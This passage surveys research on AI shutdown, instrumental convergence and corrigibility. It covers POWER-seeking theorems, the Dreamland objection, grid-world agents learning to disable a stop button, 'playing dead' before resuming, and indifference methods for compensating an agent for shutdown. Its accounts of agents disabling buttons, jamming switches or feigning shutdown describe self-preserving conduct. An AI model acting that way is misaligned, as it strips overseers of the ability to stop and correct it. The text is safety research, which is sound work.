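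The two therefore agree that modelling the chatbot as a pure text MDP produces no general tendency, and that adding the possibility of shutdown breaks the symmetry. But ofer then asked what the transition rule looks like while the computer that runs the agent is down. This is a problem of "embedded agency", which arises because an agent is part of the world it acts on. Turner had set aside the same question for Pac-Man.

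To get around it, ofer left the computer out of the modelled world. The state gives the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, and the chatbot's text appears there by magic at each step, so nobody can stop it from appearing. If every sequence of texts leaves the atoms in a different arrangement, the graph is again a regular tree. But a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might do best by hacking a bank, and it would then have a reason to stop the bank's staff from noticing and shutting down the compromised system.

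Turner's answer, which he called a "knock-down argument", is that the tendencies of optimal policies depend only on the graph's structure. The planet has the same graph as a page of numbered slots where the agent writes one string in each slot. It would be absurd to say that most reward functions over such pages favour particular strings, so most reward functions over the planet can't favour takeover either. Some individual reward functions do, possibly including the one that counts payments.

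This argument is sound for the reward functions it covers, but ofer replied that these are the wrong ones to count, and that reward functions should be weighted by how likely people are to build an AI system that pursues them. That probably means giving more weight to those with short descriptions. Turner pointed out that one can calculate POWER for such a distribution too. He said it wasn't obvious that the results would match ofer's expectations, because rewards that depend on past actions can also be written simply.

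ofer and Turner tested this disagreement on a general version of the blog, a device that logs the agent's actions and influences nothing else. Adding it to any environment turns the state graph into a regular tree. ofer argued that it would be strange if attaching a logger could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner distinguished two sets of goals. Under the original rewards, which ignore the log, every action is optimal exactly as often as before, so agents that tended to avoid shutdown still do. The tendency disappears if rewards can also depend on the log. It is then easy to reward any behaviour, for example by giving 1 when the log begins with a chosen sequence of actions and 0 otherwise.

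In ofer's view, the world may already contain such a log. A security camera in the robot's room could provide one, and so could the laws of physics, since in a deterministic and reversible world past actions can be worked out from the present state. Turner replied that a destroyed robot no longer affects what the camera records, whereas the imaginary logger keeps recording the robot's actions even after it has been blown up. Reversible physics doesn't seem to help either. By ofer's own account, an action can't be recovered from the state if another action would have had the same effect. Once a robot is off, all its actions have the same effect, so the state graph stops branching, although the present state may still reveal how the robot came to be switched off.

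One of ofer's variants avoids this reply. In it, the robot is not destroyed but shut in a small box, where it can affect only what is inside. For everyone outside, this is practically the same as destroying the robot, but its actions still leave different traces in the box, so the tree goes on branching. The two never agreed on whether "most goals" should include goals about such traces.

### Dreamland

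In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad turns a similar idea into a dilemma, which he repeats in his 2026 paper. He takes the eight-state graph in which the agent can go left, go right or enter the shutdown state ∅, and replaces ∅ with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move from any state there to any other in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

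If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Three states, D0, D1 and D2, are enough if the agent enters at D0 and can also stay in each of them. Swapping R0 with D0, R1 with D1 and R2 with D2 turns every option on the right into an option in Dreamland. Dreamland also allows the agent to stay at its entrance, unlike the room on the right. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as going right, for most reward functions and at every discount rate. The same argument applies to going left. As Thorstad argues, most agents that cannot be induced to shut down could still be induced to enter Dreamland.

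A defender of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger that the theorems identify is not "durable", by which Thorstad means that it has an easy fix, since designers can teach their agents about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer. But he argues that if an agent treats a large network much as it would treat a single shutdown state, we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state, so the defender has given up the counting argument.

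In his comments on Pac-Man, Turner effectively accepts the first answer. Dreamland does change what the agent can do, and he had already agreed that optimal policies would tend to die if death really offered that many distinguishable outcomes.

This doesn't imply an easy fix, however. An agent whose reward is the number of cars it produces gets nothing for any number of sheep, so Dreamland is worth exactly as much to it as ∅, and teaching it about Dreamland would not make it go in. The graph has no way out of Dreamland, but the builders would also have to make sure that no machine ever got out. Dreamland might keep an agent harmless, but the agent would still be running. If its model includes a further state for being switched off, and it can settle there or among the sheep, Corollary 6.14 implies that average-optimal policies tend to avoid being switched off.

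The drawback of this defence is that it relies on what designers choose to reward, not on a count of reward functions. A commenter in another forum discussion gave an example where the two differ greatly. An agent can quit a game at any of a million steps, and each possible reward function rewards it for quitting at one particular step. Throughout the first half of the game, the agent does better by carrying on under most of these reward functions. But a designer who wants the agent to quit at step 436 can just reward quitting at that step.

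### Rewards that depend on features

The second answer is more promising because a realistic reward function cannot distinguish between all states. The same commenter observed that adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases the number of possible states, but nobody would expect a trained agent to prefer the room for that reason. The commenter added that Krakovna and Kramar's result also depends on the number of terminal states.

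Turner later came to regard unrestricted permutations of rewards as unrealistic. Designers reward things they can observe, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Most permutations of such a reward would give a high value to one state and a low value to a similar one for no simple reason. He therefore analyzed rewards that depend only on weighted features of states, and permuted the weights instead.

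In Turner's first example, the agent can settle in two states on the left or three on the right. The reward depends only on the shape marking each state. The left has only triangles, while the right has circles and stars. Going right is therefore optimal for at least 2/3 of the permutations of any set of weights on the three shapes. Without the restriction to shapes, Turner could guarantee only 1/2. Ignoring differences between states can thus strengthen the tendency to keep options open.

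It can also weaken the tendency or remove it. In another example, the left path ends at the coordinates (−1, −1), the right path ends at (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The two paths are mirror images as graphs. But if both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. The theorem no longer applies, because no swap of features turns the left path into a copy of the right. The theorem applies if relabelling the states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabelling the features.

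More generally, Turner asks which reward functions are plausible. An implausible reward function should not count, even if it comes from exchanging rewards in a plausible one.

This explains what happened to the student with the blog. Suppose an agent either dies or survives, and then chooses one of two further actions. If goals can depend on the whole history of actions, two histories begin with death and two with survival, because a dead agent formally keeps choosing, so neither option has an advantage. If goals can depend only on what the agent observes, death leads to one history and survival to two. In Turner's classification, instrumental convergence is absent for goals about actions and observations together, strong for goals about histories of observations, and moderate for goals about states, as in an MDP.

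The same analysis applies to Dreamland. With N sleeping states and independent rewards, sleeping is average-optimal in N/(N + 3) of draws, because the agent could otherwise settle in L1, R1 or R2. If one feature covers all the sleeping states, Dreamland no longer contains a copy of the room on the right. Sleeping then counts as one outcome out of four and is best in 1/4 of draws, just as ∅ was. Thorstad's claim that the second answer abandons this style of argument is too strong, because the exchange of rewards still works when we count features instead of states.

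But the count then depends on how finely the features divide the world outside Dreamland. If they register only whether the agent is asleep or awake, each is best in half of the draws, however many rooms there are. Turner similarly warns that a reward with only two features can reduce the odds of survival against death to 1 to 1, even where unrestricted reward functions would favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more. To conclude that most agents avoid shutdown, one has to argue that their rewards distinguish many ways of being on and few ways of being off. That is plausible for agents with tasks in the world, but it is a claim about how agents evaluate states. Thorstad wrote in his 2024 paper that once the discussion turns to such claims, the defender loses most of Turner and colleagues' results. The feature version preserves more of those results than he allows, but it needs a premise that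 the original theorems do not supply.

For many ordinary tasks, the conclusion follows almost entirely from this premise. Turner considers agents that play the strategy game StarCraft II and are rewarded with a weighted sum of the resources they hold at the end. If every weight is zero, training has no effect and the agent soon loses. If every weight is negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, and after that its training favors neither losing nor surviving. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather that resource, and no rearrangement of the weights produces an agent that simply tends to die. A similar agent in the building game Minecraft, rewarded for the iron and coal in chests near its starting point after two days of game time, tends to stay alive if it learns well enough and either weight is positive. Such agents would have no reason to enter Dreamland, where there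 is no iron. Turner admits that one could have worked this out without any theory.

### Power without relabelling

The problem with Dreamland arises because relabelling treats a choice among sheep as equivalent to a choice among rooms. Other formal work on instrumental convergence uses different definitions and might avoid this problem.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine an agent with randomly selected desires. It finds that instrumental rationality biases the agent towards choices that leave less up to chance and towards preserving its desires. Gallow has also described a bias towards early actions that leave more choices for later, and this one still seems to have the problem. In a forum discussion of a draft, he explained that more contingency plans begin with such actions because there are more choices to plan for. On that reasoning, every extra sheep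 that the agent can choose to count adds to the number of plans that begin by entering Dreamland. Such actions also tend to leave more up to chance, which the first bias works against, and he said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given case.

He added that objections should target how he spreads probabilities over desires. One critic objected to the model's assumption that how well one possible world satisfies the agent's desires gives no information about how well another does, arguing that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly. Thorstad's sophisticated agent does this with the sheep.

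*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* comes closer to avoiding this problem. Under its simplest definition, which involves no relabelling, one situation gives an agent at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery over final outcomes that the other offers. If it also offers further lotteries, an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose it. Dreamland does not threaten this result. Dreamland and the rooms have no outcomes in common, so the definition ranks neither above the other, however many sheep there are. The size of Dreamland matters again under a broader definition in the same paper, which allows relabelling.

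The paper applies the simple definition to survival. A dead agent can only do nothing, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. If a living agent can get that same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and usually more. The paper calls this assumption an idealisation. It holds only if the outcomes do not include whether the agent is dead or merely idle. If they do, a living agent cannot get the dead agent's lottery by doing nothing, and the definition no longer ranks survival above death.

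The argument therefore depends on whether any outcome represents shutdown, not on how many states do. It resembles the version of the small decision problem in which "off" and A were the same state and "on" was optimal in every draw. The survival argument doesn't cover an agent that can tell being off from being idle and cares about the difference, while Turner and colleagues' corollary applies only to agents that can tell them apart.

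Even when everyone agrees on the outcomes, the paper proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first situation, which is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless prefers the second, which is worth 1/4 to it, while the first is worth 1/9. Which choice is more common depends on how the agents got their goals.

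## A grid-world agent that was never interrupted in training

In the problems so far, an analyst decided what the agent's model contained. An agent that learns by trial and error forms its own estimates, using only what happens during training. If nobody interrupts it then, it can't learn how an interruption affects its reward. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) studied such an agent in an early, very simple experiment. They also proposed a way to keep an agent from learning about this effect when people do need to interrupt it.

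### Fifty presses of a red button

The agent moves around a small grid. It earns 10 points for each step it spends in a blue cell, which stands for doing its job, and loses 1 point for each step it spends anywhere else. A simulated human walks a fixed circuit, moving once every five steps, and presses a button on reaching the red cell that contains it. A remote control then steers the agent away from the blue cell in a random direction until the human walks on. The agent can also perform a "disable" action. If it does this in the red cell, the human can no longer interrupt it. Training lasts 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

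The agent learns by tabular Q-learning. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. This number estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions afterwards. After each step it adjusts the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent never predicts the next state, so it has a model only in the sense that it behaves as if it planned with one.

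An agent that spends b of its 1,000 steps in the blue cell earns 10b − (1,000 − b) = 11b − 1,000 points, so the published totals reveal how it spent its time:

| When the human presses the button | Reward | Steps in the blue cell | Does the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | 997 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | 605 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | 995 | Yes |

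If nobody presses the button, the agent earns the maximum of 9,967 points by walking to the blue cell and staying there. An agent that was never interrupted in training does not resist when the human later presses the button 50 times in a trial. It walks back to the blue cell each time and loses 4,312 points in total, although it could have prevented this loss by giving up 22 points. An agent that meets the human during training learns to take a two-step detour to disable the button before going to the blue cell.

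The ignorant agent leaves the button alone because its table contains no loss from being interrupted. The entry for staying in the blue cell comes from trials in which staying there always succeeded, and the entry for disabling the button comes from trials in which doing so only wasted time. Freezing the table preserves both estimates. When the remote control releases the agent, the agent already has a good action for the cell it is in, and nothing records how it got there. This is close to unreachable shutdown, because the table covers every cell an interruption can lead to but was learned without any interruptions. Q-learning also makes no allowance for events that haven't happened yet, unlike the estimator in the button problem that began with one imaginary press.

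If learning continued, the agent's learned values would come to reflect the loss. Suppose γ is 0.99, so that the agent values staying in the blue cell at 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. It chooses to stay, but a press moves it to a neighbouring cell. It receives −1, and its new position is still worth 1,000 because it can return in one step. The new estimate for staying is therefore −1 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 989, and with α = 0.1 the learned value falls from 1,000 to 998.9. Further presses keep lowering the values of situations in which the button works, but not of those in which it is disabled. Eventually, disabling the button becomes worth the two-step detour. Riedl and Harrison don't report what happens when an ignorant agent starts learning again, but it would probably end up like the agent in the last row of the table. They add that if the button were farther away, random exploration would take much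 longer to discover the advantage of disabling it.

More recent experiments found the same result in agents that were interrupted during training. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained small neural networks to reach a goal beyond a tile that shut them down with probability 0.9 unless they had first pushed a button. Of 64 networks that could not refuse the shutdown signal, 40 pushed the button in one version of the grid and 51 in another. Networks that could refuse the signal without penalty usually did so and rarely went near the button. Hudson first gave all the networks examples of good routes, some of which passed the button, so the experiment is weak evidence about how soon an agent would find the button unaided. In the simulations in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, with the child's own reward set at 6, the child learned to switch the mother off frequently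 in all five runs of each condition where she stops it.

Neither experiment includes agents that were never interrupted in training, so the evidence that such agents leave the button alone still comes from a single small grid. The result isn't surprising, though, because the explanation is simple.

### A locked door and a longer trial

Riedl and Harrison warn that hiding the button from an agent's sensors doesn't prevent it from learning to avoid interruption. The agent may infer from other observations that a button exists, but it can also learn without knowing about the button. If it happens to lock a door or disable the human operator, the trial lasts longer and the agent earns more reward, so it can learn to repeat the action without learning why it helps.

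The warning distinguishes an encoding that omits the button from a training history in which no one presses it. An encoding that omits the button can still include the door. States where the door is locked will then acquire higher values than states where it is open, because the agent loses less reward in them.

If the encoding also leaves out the door, the outcome depends on the learning rule. Q-learning updates each entry using the value of the next state, which is now the same whether or not the door is locked, so the agent learns to treat locking it as a wasted step. A rule that credits every action with the trial's total reward would still favour locking the door, because trials in which the agent did so earned more. Removing information from the state can therefore leave the incentive to lock the door in place, even though no state represents shutdown.

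Riedl and Harrison consider two other simple remedies. The designers could switch off learning whenever somebody presses the button, but if this ends the trial, the agent still collects less total reward in it. They could also give the agent extra reward to replace what it loses, but the amount is difficult to calculate and the agent must receive it in the right states. Too little leaves the agent with an incentive to avoid interruption, and too much can give it an incentive to seek interruption. Other researchers have altered the learning rule so that it ignores interruptions.

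Small grids of this kind remain a common test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) made one of them a standard problem for designing agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) both reuse it with agents built on language models. In the latter, one tile has a 50 per cent chance of freezing the agent in each episode, and a button prevents this. The agent receives a written description of the layout and how its actions work, but no safety objective. It has to learn from experience which behaviour is safe, though the description gives it more information than the grid-world agent had when training began.

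### An interruption the agent doesn't notice

Riedl and Harrison propose letting the agent keep earning reward in a simulation. Pressing the button connects the agent's sensors to a virtual copy of its surroundings, sends its commands to a virtual body, and stops the physical robot so that a person can steer it. In the agent's data, it is still in the blue cell, earning 10 points per step.

The agent may register that somebody has pressed the button, but the simulation rewards interrupted and uninterrupted steps equally, so disabling the button takes the agent two steps and gains it nothing. The effect is similar in the small decision problem, where an encoding that merged shutdown with state A removed the reward for being off from the comparison.

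Returning the agent to the real robot is harder, because the person may have moved the robot elsewhere. If the agent suddenly found itself far from the blue cell, it would lose reward on the way back and could learn to blame the button. The return therefore has two phases:

- A copy of the agent takes over the robot and follows the existing table without learning, while the original stays in the simulation and keeps learning. The copy continues until it reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever observed.
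- The copy disappears, and the robot receives the original's table and resumes learning.

The copy must reach the highest observed reward because a transfer to a lower reward would reduce the value of the last simulated state, and the agent might then start to prefer disabling the button.

With this procedure the agent earned 9,967, the same as an agent that nobody interrupts, and never learned to disable the button. That total is the agent's reward, which leaves out the 263 steps the robot spent under remote control or on its way back. If those steps had counted at −1 each, the trial would have been worth about 7,074.

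Without the two phases, the agent earned 9,758 points. It never disabled the button in 10,000 trials, although doing so would have lost it 22 points and saved it far more, so its good behaviour seems to have come from incomplete learning. Riedl and Harrison then moved the button by one cell and changed the reward outside the blue cell from −1 to 0. In this version, the agent trained without the two phases disabled the button every time, while the full procedure still prevented the agent from learning to do so.

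Riedl and Harrison acknowledge that they have no proof their method works in general, and a grid is far easier to simulate convincingly than a street or a hospital. The agent could learn to avoid the button if the task were harder in the simulation, or to interrupt itself if the task were easier there. The simulated copy must also be able to find its way back using what it has learned so far. They offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and change the code that redirects its sensors.

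This last limitation seems the most serious. The method depends on the agent continuing to believe something false, and a more capable agent has more ways to discover that it is false. Even in the grid, the agent kept this belief only because the designers controlled everything it could observe about its interruption, including the journey back.

### A trained agent that meets shutdown for the first time

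The agent that was never interrupted in training leaves the button alone when it encounters it afterwards. This seems to contradict Krakovna and Kramar, who prove that a trained agent facing a choice about shutdown in a new situation will probably avoid shutdown.

The argument starts from the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. Its behaviour fit both a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

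In the shutdown setting, where one action in a new state leads to a terminal state, let r(T) be the terminal state's one-time reward. Let r(C) be the reward of some other state that the agent can keep returning to, and V the discounted number of visits it can pay there, counted from the next step. If some goal in the set makes shutdown the best choice, then

r(T) ≥ V · r(C)

If V is greater than 1 and a goal favours shutdown, then r(T) must be greater than r(C), leaving ties aside. Swapping the two rewards makes returning to C worth V · r(T) and shutting down worth only r(C), so the swapped goal favours staying on. It is still in the training-compatible set, because neither state occurred in training. If there are n states like C, every goal that favours shutdown has n distinct counterparts that favour avoiding it, which gives the fraction n/(n+1) mentioned earlier.

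Meeting the condition on V depends on how patient the agent is (γ) and how many steps away the state is. At γ = ½, a state that the agent enters on the next step and never leaves has V = 2. If the state takes one step longer to reach, V is exactly 1, which is not enough. At γ = 0.99, the two values are 100 and 99, so both meet the condition.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal in training and that each goal compatible with training is equally likely. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a high discount rate. Finally, they assume that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state, because training partly fixes the rewards of training states, so those rewards cannot be exchanged freely. They ask for work that relaxes these assumptions. *The Veto Variable* notes that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that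 it replaces one idealisation, optimal behaviour, with another, compatibility with training.

The list should also require that the agent's choice depend on where the shutdown action leads, because the proof compares r(T) with V · r(C). If the agent expects that action to have the same effects as one of the others, r(T) has no influence on its choice, and exchanging r(T) with r(C) no longer shows that it would avoid shutdown. In the small decision problem, this was true of the agent that expected "off" to lead to the hub.

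A Q-table falls short in a more basic way, because its entries for states the agent has never visited still have their initial values. Those values reflect how the programmer set up the table, not what the agent wants. The theorem concerns an agent that faces a new goal-relevant choice and knows what the options lead to, whereas the grid-world agent has only its old table. Interruption also returns the agent to cells it visited in training, a case the theorem excludes, so the two results are compatible.

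In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes a different assumption, that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. If a person finds an unattended albino snake for the first time, the number of bad things they could do with it hardly affects the chance that they will walk away, because what they have already learned about theft and snakes covers the new case. Thorstad argues that today's leading systems also learn to respond to the relevant features of a situation, so a system that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It may likewise have learned to honour shutdown requests. He adds that Krakovna and Kramar don't try to show that training contains too few such requests, which would be a more worrying claim.

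The objection is persuasive against the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly from the goal set. But an agent that can extend its values to an unfamiliar switch can probably also work out what the switch does. If an agent learns from features, the theorem's assumption about goals is therefore less plausible, but its unstated assumption that the agent knows what the switch does is more plausible. A lookup table can do neither, so it reliably stays ignorant of the switch, but this also makes its behaviour hard to generalise to agents that learn from features.

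### When an agent that accepts shutdown keeps accepting it

Krakovna and Kramar consider a large change between training and deployment. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) consider a small one, asking whether an agent that shuts down in one MDP will still do so in a similar one. They model shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave.

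To say how similar two states are, they use a bisimulation metric:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) }

For each action a, this adds the difference in immediate reward to the difference in where the action leads. W measures how far probability must move to turn one set of outcomes into the other, with distance measured by d itself, so states count as similar only if their futures are similar too. The weights c_R and c_T sum to 1. A related definition compares states in different MDPs and yields a distance between whole MDPs.

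Suppose that every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. The theorem then guarantees that in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no unsafe state closely resembles a safe one.

The last condition is essential, as an example of "playing dead" shows. Gunter and colleagues add a state that is almost indistinguishable from shutdown, except that one action gives the agent a small chance of getting out. They redirect every route that used to end in shutdown to this new state. The change can be arbitrarily small, yet no nearly optimal policy in the new MDP ever shuts down. The agent follows the same path as before and waits for a long time, so an observer who stopped watching during the wait would see no difference, but it then resumes its activities.

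Under the theorem, an agent that is willing to shut down stays willing after a small change, but the uninterrupted agent was never willing. In the button problem with γ = 0.99, an agent with p = 0 leaves the button alone and runs forever. It never reaches a safe state, so it fails the theorem's premise even before anything changes. Raising p to 0.01 changes the transition probabilities only slightly, but it makes disabling the button optimal.

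A frozen policy behaves differently, and Gunter and colleagues have a separate result for it. They assume that the policy responds smoothly to small changes in its input, as a neural network can, and calculate how fast the probability of eventual shutdown can fall when the MDP changes slightly. With a single safe state, the bound per unit of change is

1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where λ, between 0 and 1, is larger the longer the agent tends to wander before it shuts down. At λ = 0.9 the bound is 110, so a change of size 0.001 could lower the probability by at most 0.11, if the change is small enough for the theorem to apply. At λ = 0.99 the bound is 10,100, and the same change is no longer limited in any useful way.

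The probability can rise without any such limit. If a frozen agent always leaves the button alone, increasing p from 0 to any positive number raises its chance of eventually being shut down from 0 to 1. In the favourable half of Riedl and Harrison's experiment, the agent had not learned to accept interruptions, but its fixed behaviour happened to allow them.

Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes their theorems permit may be too small to matter in practice, and that an agent can satisfy their definition of safety while resisting shutdown for some time. The definition is also too easy to satisfy. If every step has a 1/N chance of shutdown, any agent shuts down within N steps on average, however dangerous it is before then.

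Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether an attitude to shutdown carries over to new environments. They trained neural networks to collect coins in 976 small grids, each with a button that postpones shutdown, and then tested them in 200 new grids. The reward discouraged agents from repeatedly choosing episodes of the same length. It was meant to make them choose at random between a short and a long episode, and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available. On a measure of randomness that reaches 1 when two lengths are equally likely, agents trained with two standard algorithms averaged 0.75 and 0.77 in the new grids. The share of available coins they collected, given the chosen length, was also 11 and 18 per cent larger than that of agents trained with an ordinary reward.

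These agents could see how many steps remained before shutdown and how the button changed that number. They had met shutdown in every episode, and their trained response to it carried over to the new grids. The test grids also came from the same family of designs as the training grids, so this is closer to the small changes that Gunter and colleagues study than to the unfamiliar situation in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem.

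## Agents that know about the stop button but plan as if it will not be pressed

An agent that nobody interrupted in training leaves the stop button alone only until it learns what the button does. A designer could instead build an agent that ignores shutdown when making choices, however much it learns. AI safety researchers call this approach *ignorance*. They contrast it with indifference, in which the designer compensates the agent for shutdown, and with uncertainty, in which the agent keeps the switch because it is unsure what its human wants, as in the off-switch game. The name "ignorance" is slightly misleading, because the agent may know exactly when someone will press the button and still not take it into account.

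### Effective disbelief

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, formalize this idea as effective disbelief. In their opening example, someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knows the coin is fair will do the same if they get a fixed payment after heads whatever they bet, because their bet then matters only if the coin lands tails.

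Let Z be the event that the agent should disregard. Write h for everything the agent has done and observed so far, hₙ for a complete history that continues h, and R(hₙ) for the total reward in that history. μ(hₙ | h, π) is the probability of the history if the agent follows policy π. The indicator I(hₙ) is 1 if Z doesn't happen in the history and 0 if it does. The agent then ranks policies by

V\_¬Z(π) = Σ R(hₙ) I(hₙ) μ(hₙ | h, π) / Σ I(hₙ) μ(hₙ | h, π)

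where both sums run over all complete histories. The numerator leaves out every history that contains Z, and the denominator rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

For example, suppose a robot's operators toss a coin each morning and switch the robot off at noon if it lands heads. The robot has time for one job. A long job gives a reward of 10, but only if the robot is still running in the afternoon. A short job gives a reward of 6 before noon. An ordinary agent values the long job at ½ × 10 = 5, so it chooses the short one. An agent that disregards the switch-off values the long job at (½ × 10)/½ = 10 and the short job at (½ × 6)/½ = 6, so it chooses the long job and gets no reward on half of all days.

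Now give the robot its ordinary beliefs back, but pay it a fixed total c on every day when the operators switch it off, whatever it has done. The long job is then worth ½c + 5 and the short job ½c + 3, so the robot takes the long job whatever the size of c. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this holds in general. Under the changed rewards, a policy is worth

P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · V\_¬Z(π)

and if the agent's policy cannot affect P(Z), this ranks policies in the same order as V\_¬Z(π) alone. Disbelieving in an event therefore leads to the same behaviour as receiving a fixed reward whenever it happens.

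An agent can also disregard the absence of oversight, as in their example of a robot at a concert venue. The robot is supposed to give wristbands only to guests it judges to be adults, and it later earns 1 for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. A human checks one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake and fines the robot 1 for it. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per guest, while judging honestly earns about 0.50. The designers then make it disregard the possibility that no human checks, so it plans as if every guest will be checked. Two-thirds of the guests who look like adults are adults, so giving one of them a wristband is now worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. Giving one to a guest who looks too young is worth −⅓, and refusing either guest is worth 0. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, although it still knows that checks are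 rare.

Both proofs require the event to be *unriggable*, meaning its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The morning coin toss and the random checks meet this condition, but a stop button usually doesn't, because the agent can break it or stand in front of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that if the agent's beliefs differ from the truth, designers should apply these methods to the agent's beliefs. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on whether the agent thinks it can influence the button.

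The two designs behave differently if the robot can give up 1 unit of reward to jam the switch and then do the long job. A robot that gives shutdown probability zero values jamming at 9 and leaving the switch alone at 10, so it doesn't jam. For a robot that gets a fixed reward c for being shut down, leaving the switch alone is worth ½c + 5, so it jams the switch whenever c is below 8. If it can also switch itself off and collect c, it does so whenever c is above 10.

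Under the formula, an agent can even gain by pressing the button. Suppose the robot can take a gamble with an equal chance of yielding 12 or 0, then switch itself off if it loses. The formula excludes the losing histories because they contain a shutdown, so it values this plan at 12, which is more than the value of the long job. An agent whose model gives shutdown probability zero values the gamble at 6, because pressing the button has no effect in that model. If the agent can influence the button, changing the model it plans with is therefore safer than excluding histories that contain a shutdown.

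### How much compensation makes an agent indifferent

If the agent can tamper with the switch, compensation works only if it matches what the agent would lose. Suppose an action earns r now, after which someone presses the button with probability p. Let V be the value of carrying on from the next state and C the payment for being shut down there. The action is then worth

r + γ[(1 − p)V + pC]

If C equals V, the bracket equals V and p drops out, so the agent ranks its actions as if p were zero. Ties aside, a compensated agent then behaves like one that disregards shutdown, even if the compensated agent can raise or lower p.

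Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a reward corrective. They define it for an agent that switches from reward function R to R′ at a fixed time. At the switch, the agent receives the best value it could still have expected under R, minus the value it now expects under R′. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. If R′ is always zero, as after a shutdown, only the first term remains, so the corrective reward is C = V.

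The reward C that the agent receives for being shut down has to be accurate. In the button problem with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, leaving the button alone is worth (1 + 0.0099C)/0.0199, which is 100 if C is 100. Disabling the button is worth 99, so the agent disables it if C is below about 98. If the agent can also press the button itself, using a step that earns no reward, pressing it is worth 0.99C, and the agent does so if C is above about 102. An agent that plans with p = 0 doesn't need a shutdown reward, so its designer doesn't have to choose C.

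Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the correction is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest making the subtracted term slightly smaller, so that the agent would lose expected reward by deleting the correction. But if the new reward function always gives zero reward, the subtracted term is already zero and this adjustment has no effect.

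### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

An agent that learns from experience might take account of interruptions even if nobody wants it to. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. But half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If a trip is worth 1 and the same time spent sorting is worth 0.6, the interruptions reduce the average value of a trip to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. This happens even though the designers' reward function is correct, because their interventions change the task.

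Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. During the interruption, a separate policy chooses the actions, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. The agent's record shows these actions as if the agent had chosen them itself. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after enough learning, its own policy becomes as good as the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

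Some learning rules have this property and others don't. Q-learning, as in Riedl and Harrison's grid, updates its estimates using the best action available in the next state. Sarsa, a closely related method, moves the estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

In an example from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, an agent with discount factor γ = ½ can stay in state s₁ and get a reward of 0.9 at every step. It can also take an action that gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, where it can get 1 again. Without interruptions, the discounted return is 1.8 for staying in s₁ and 2 for going to s₂. But in s₂, the interruption policy takes over at least half of the time and forces an action that gives no reward.

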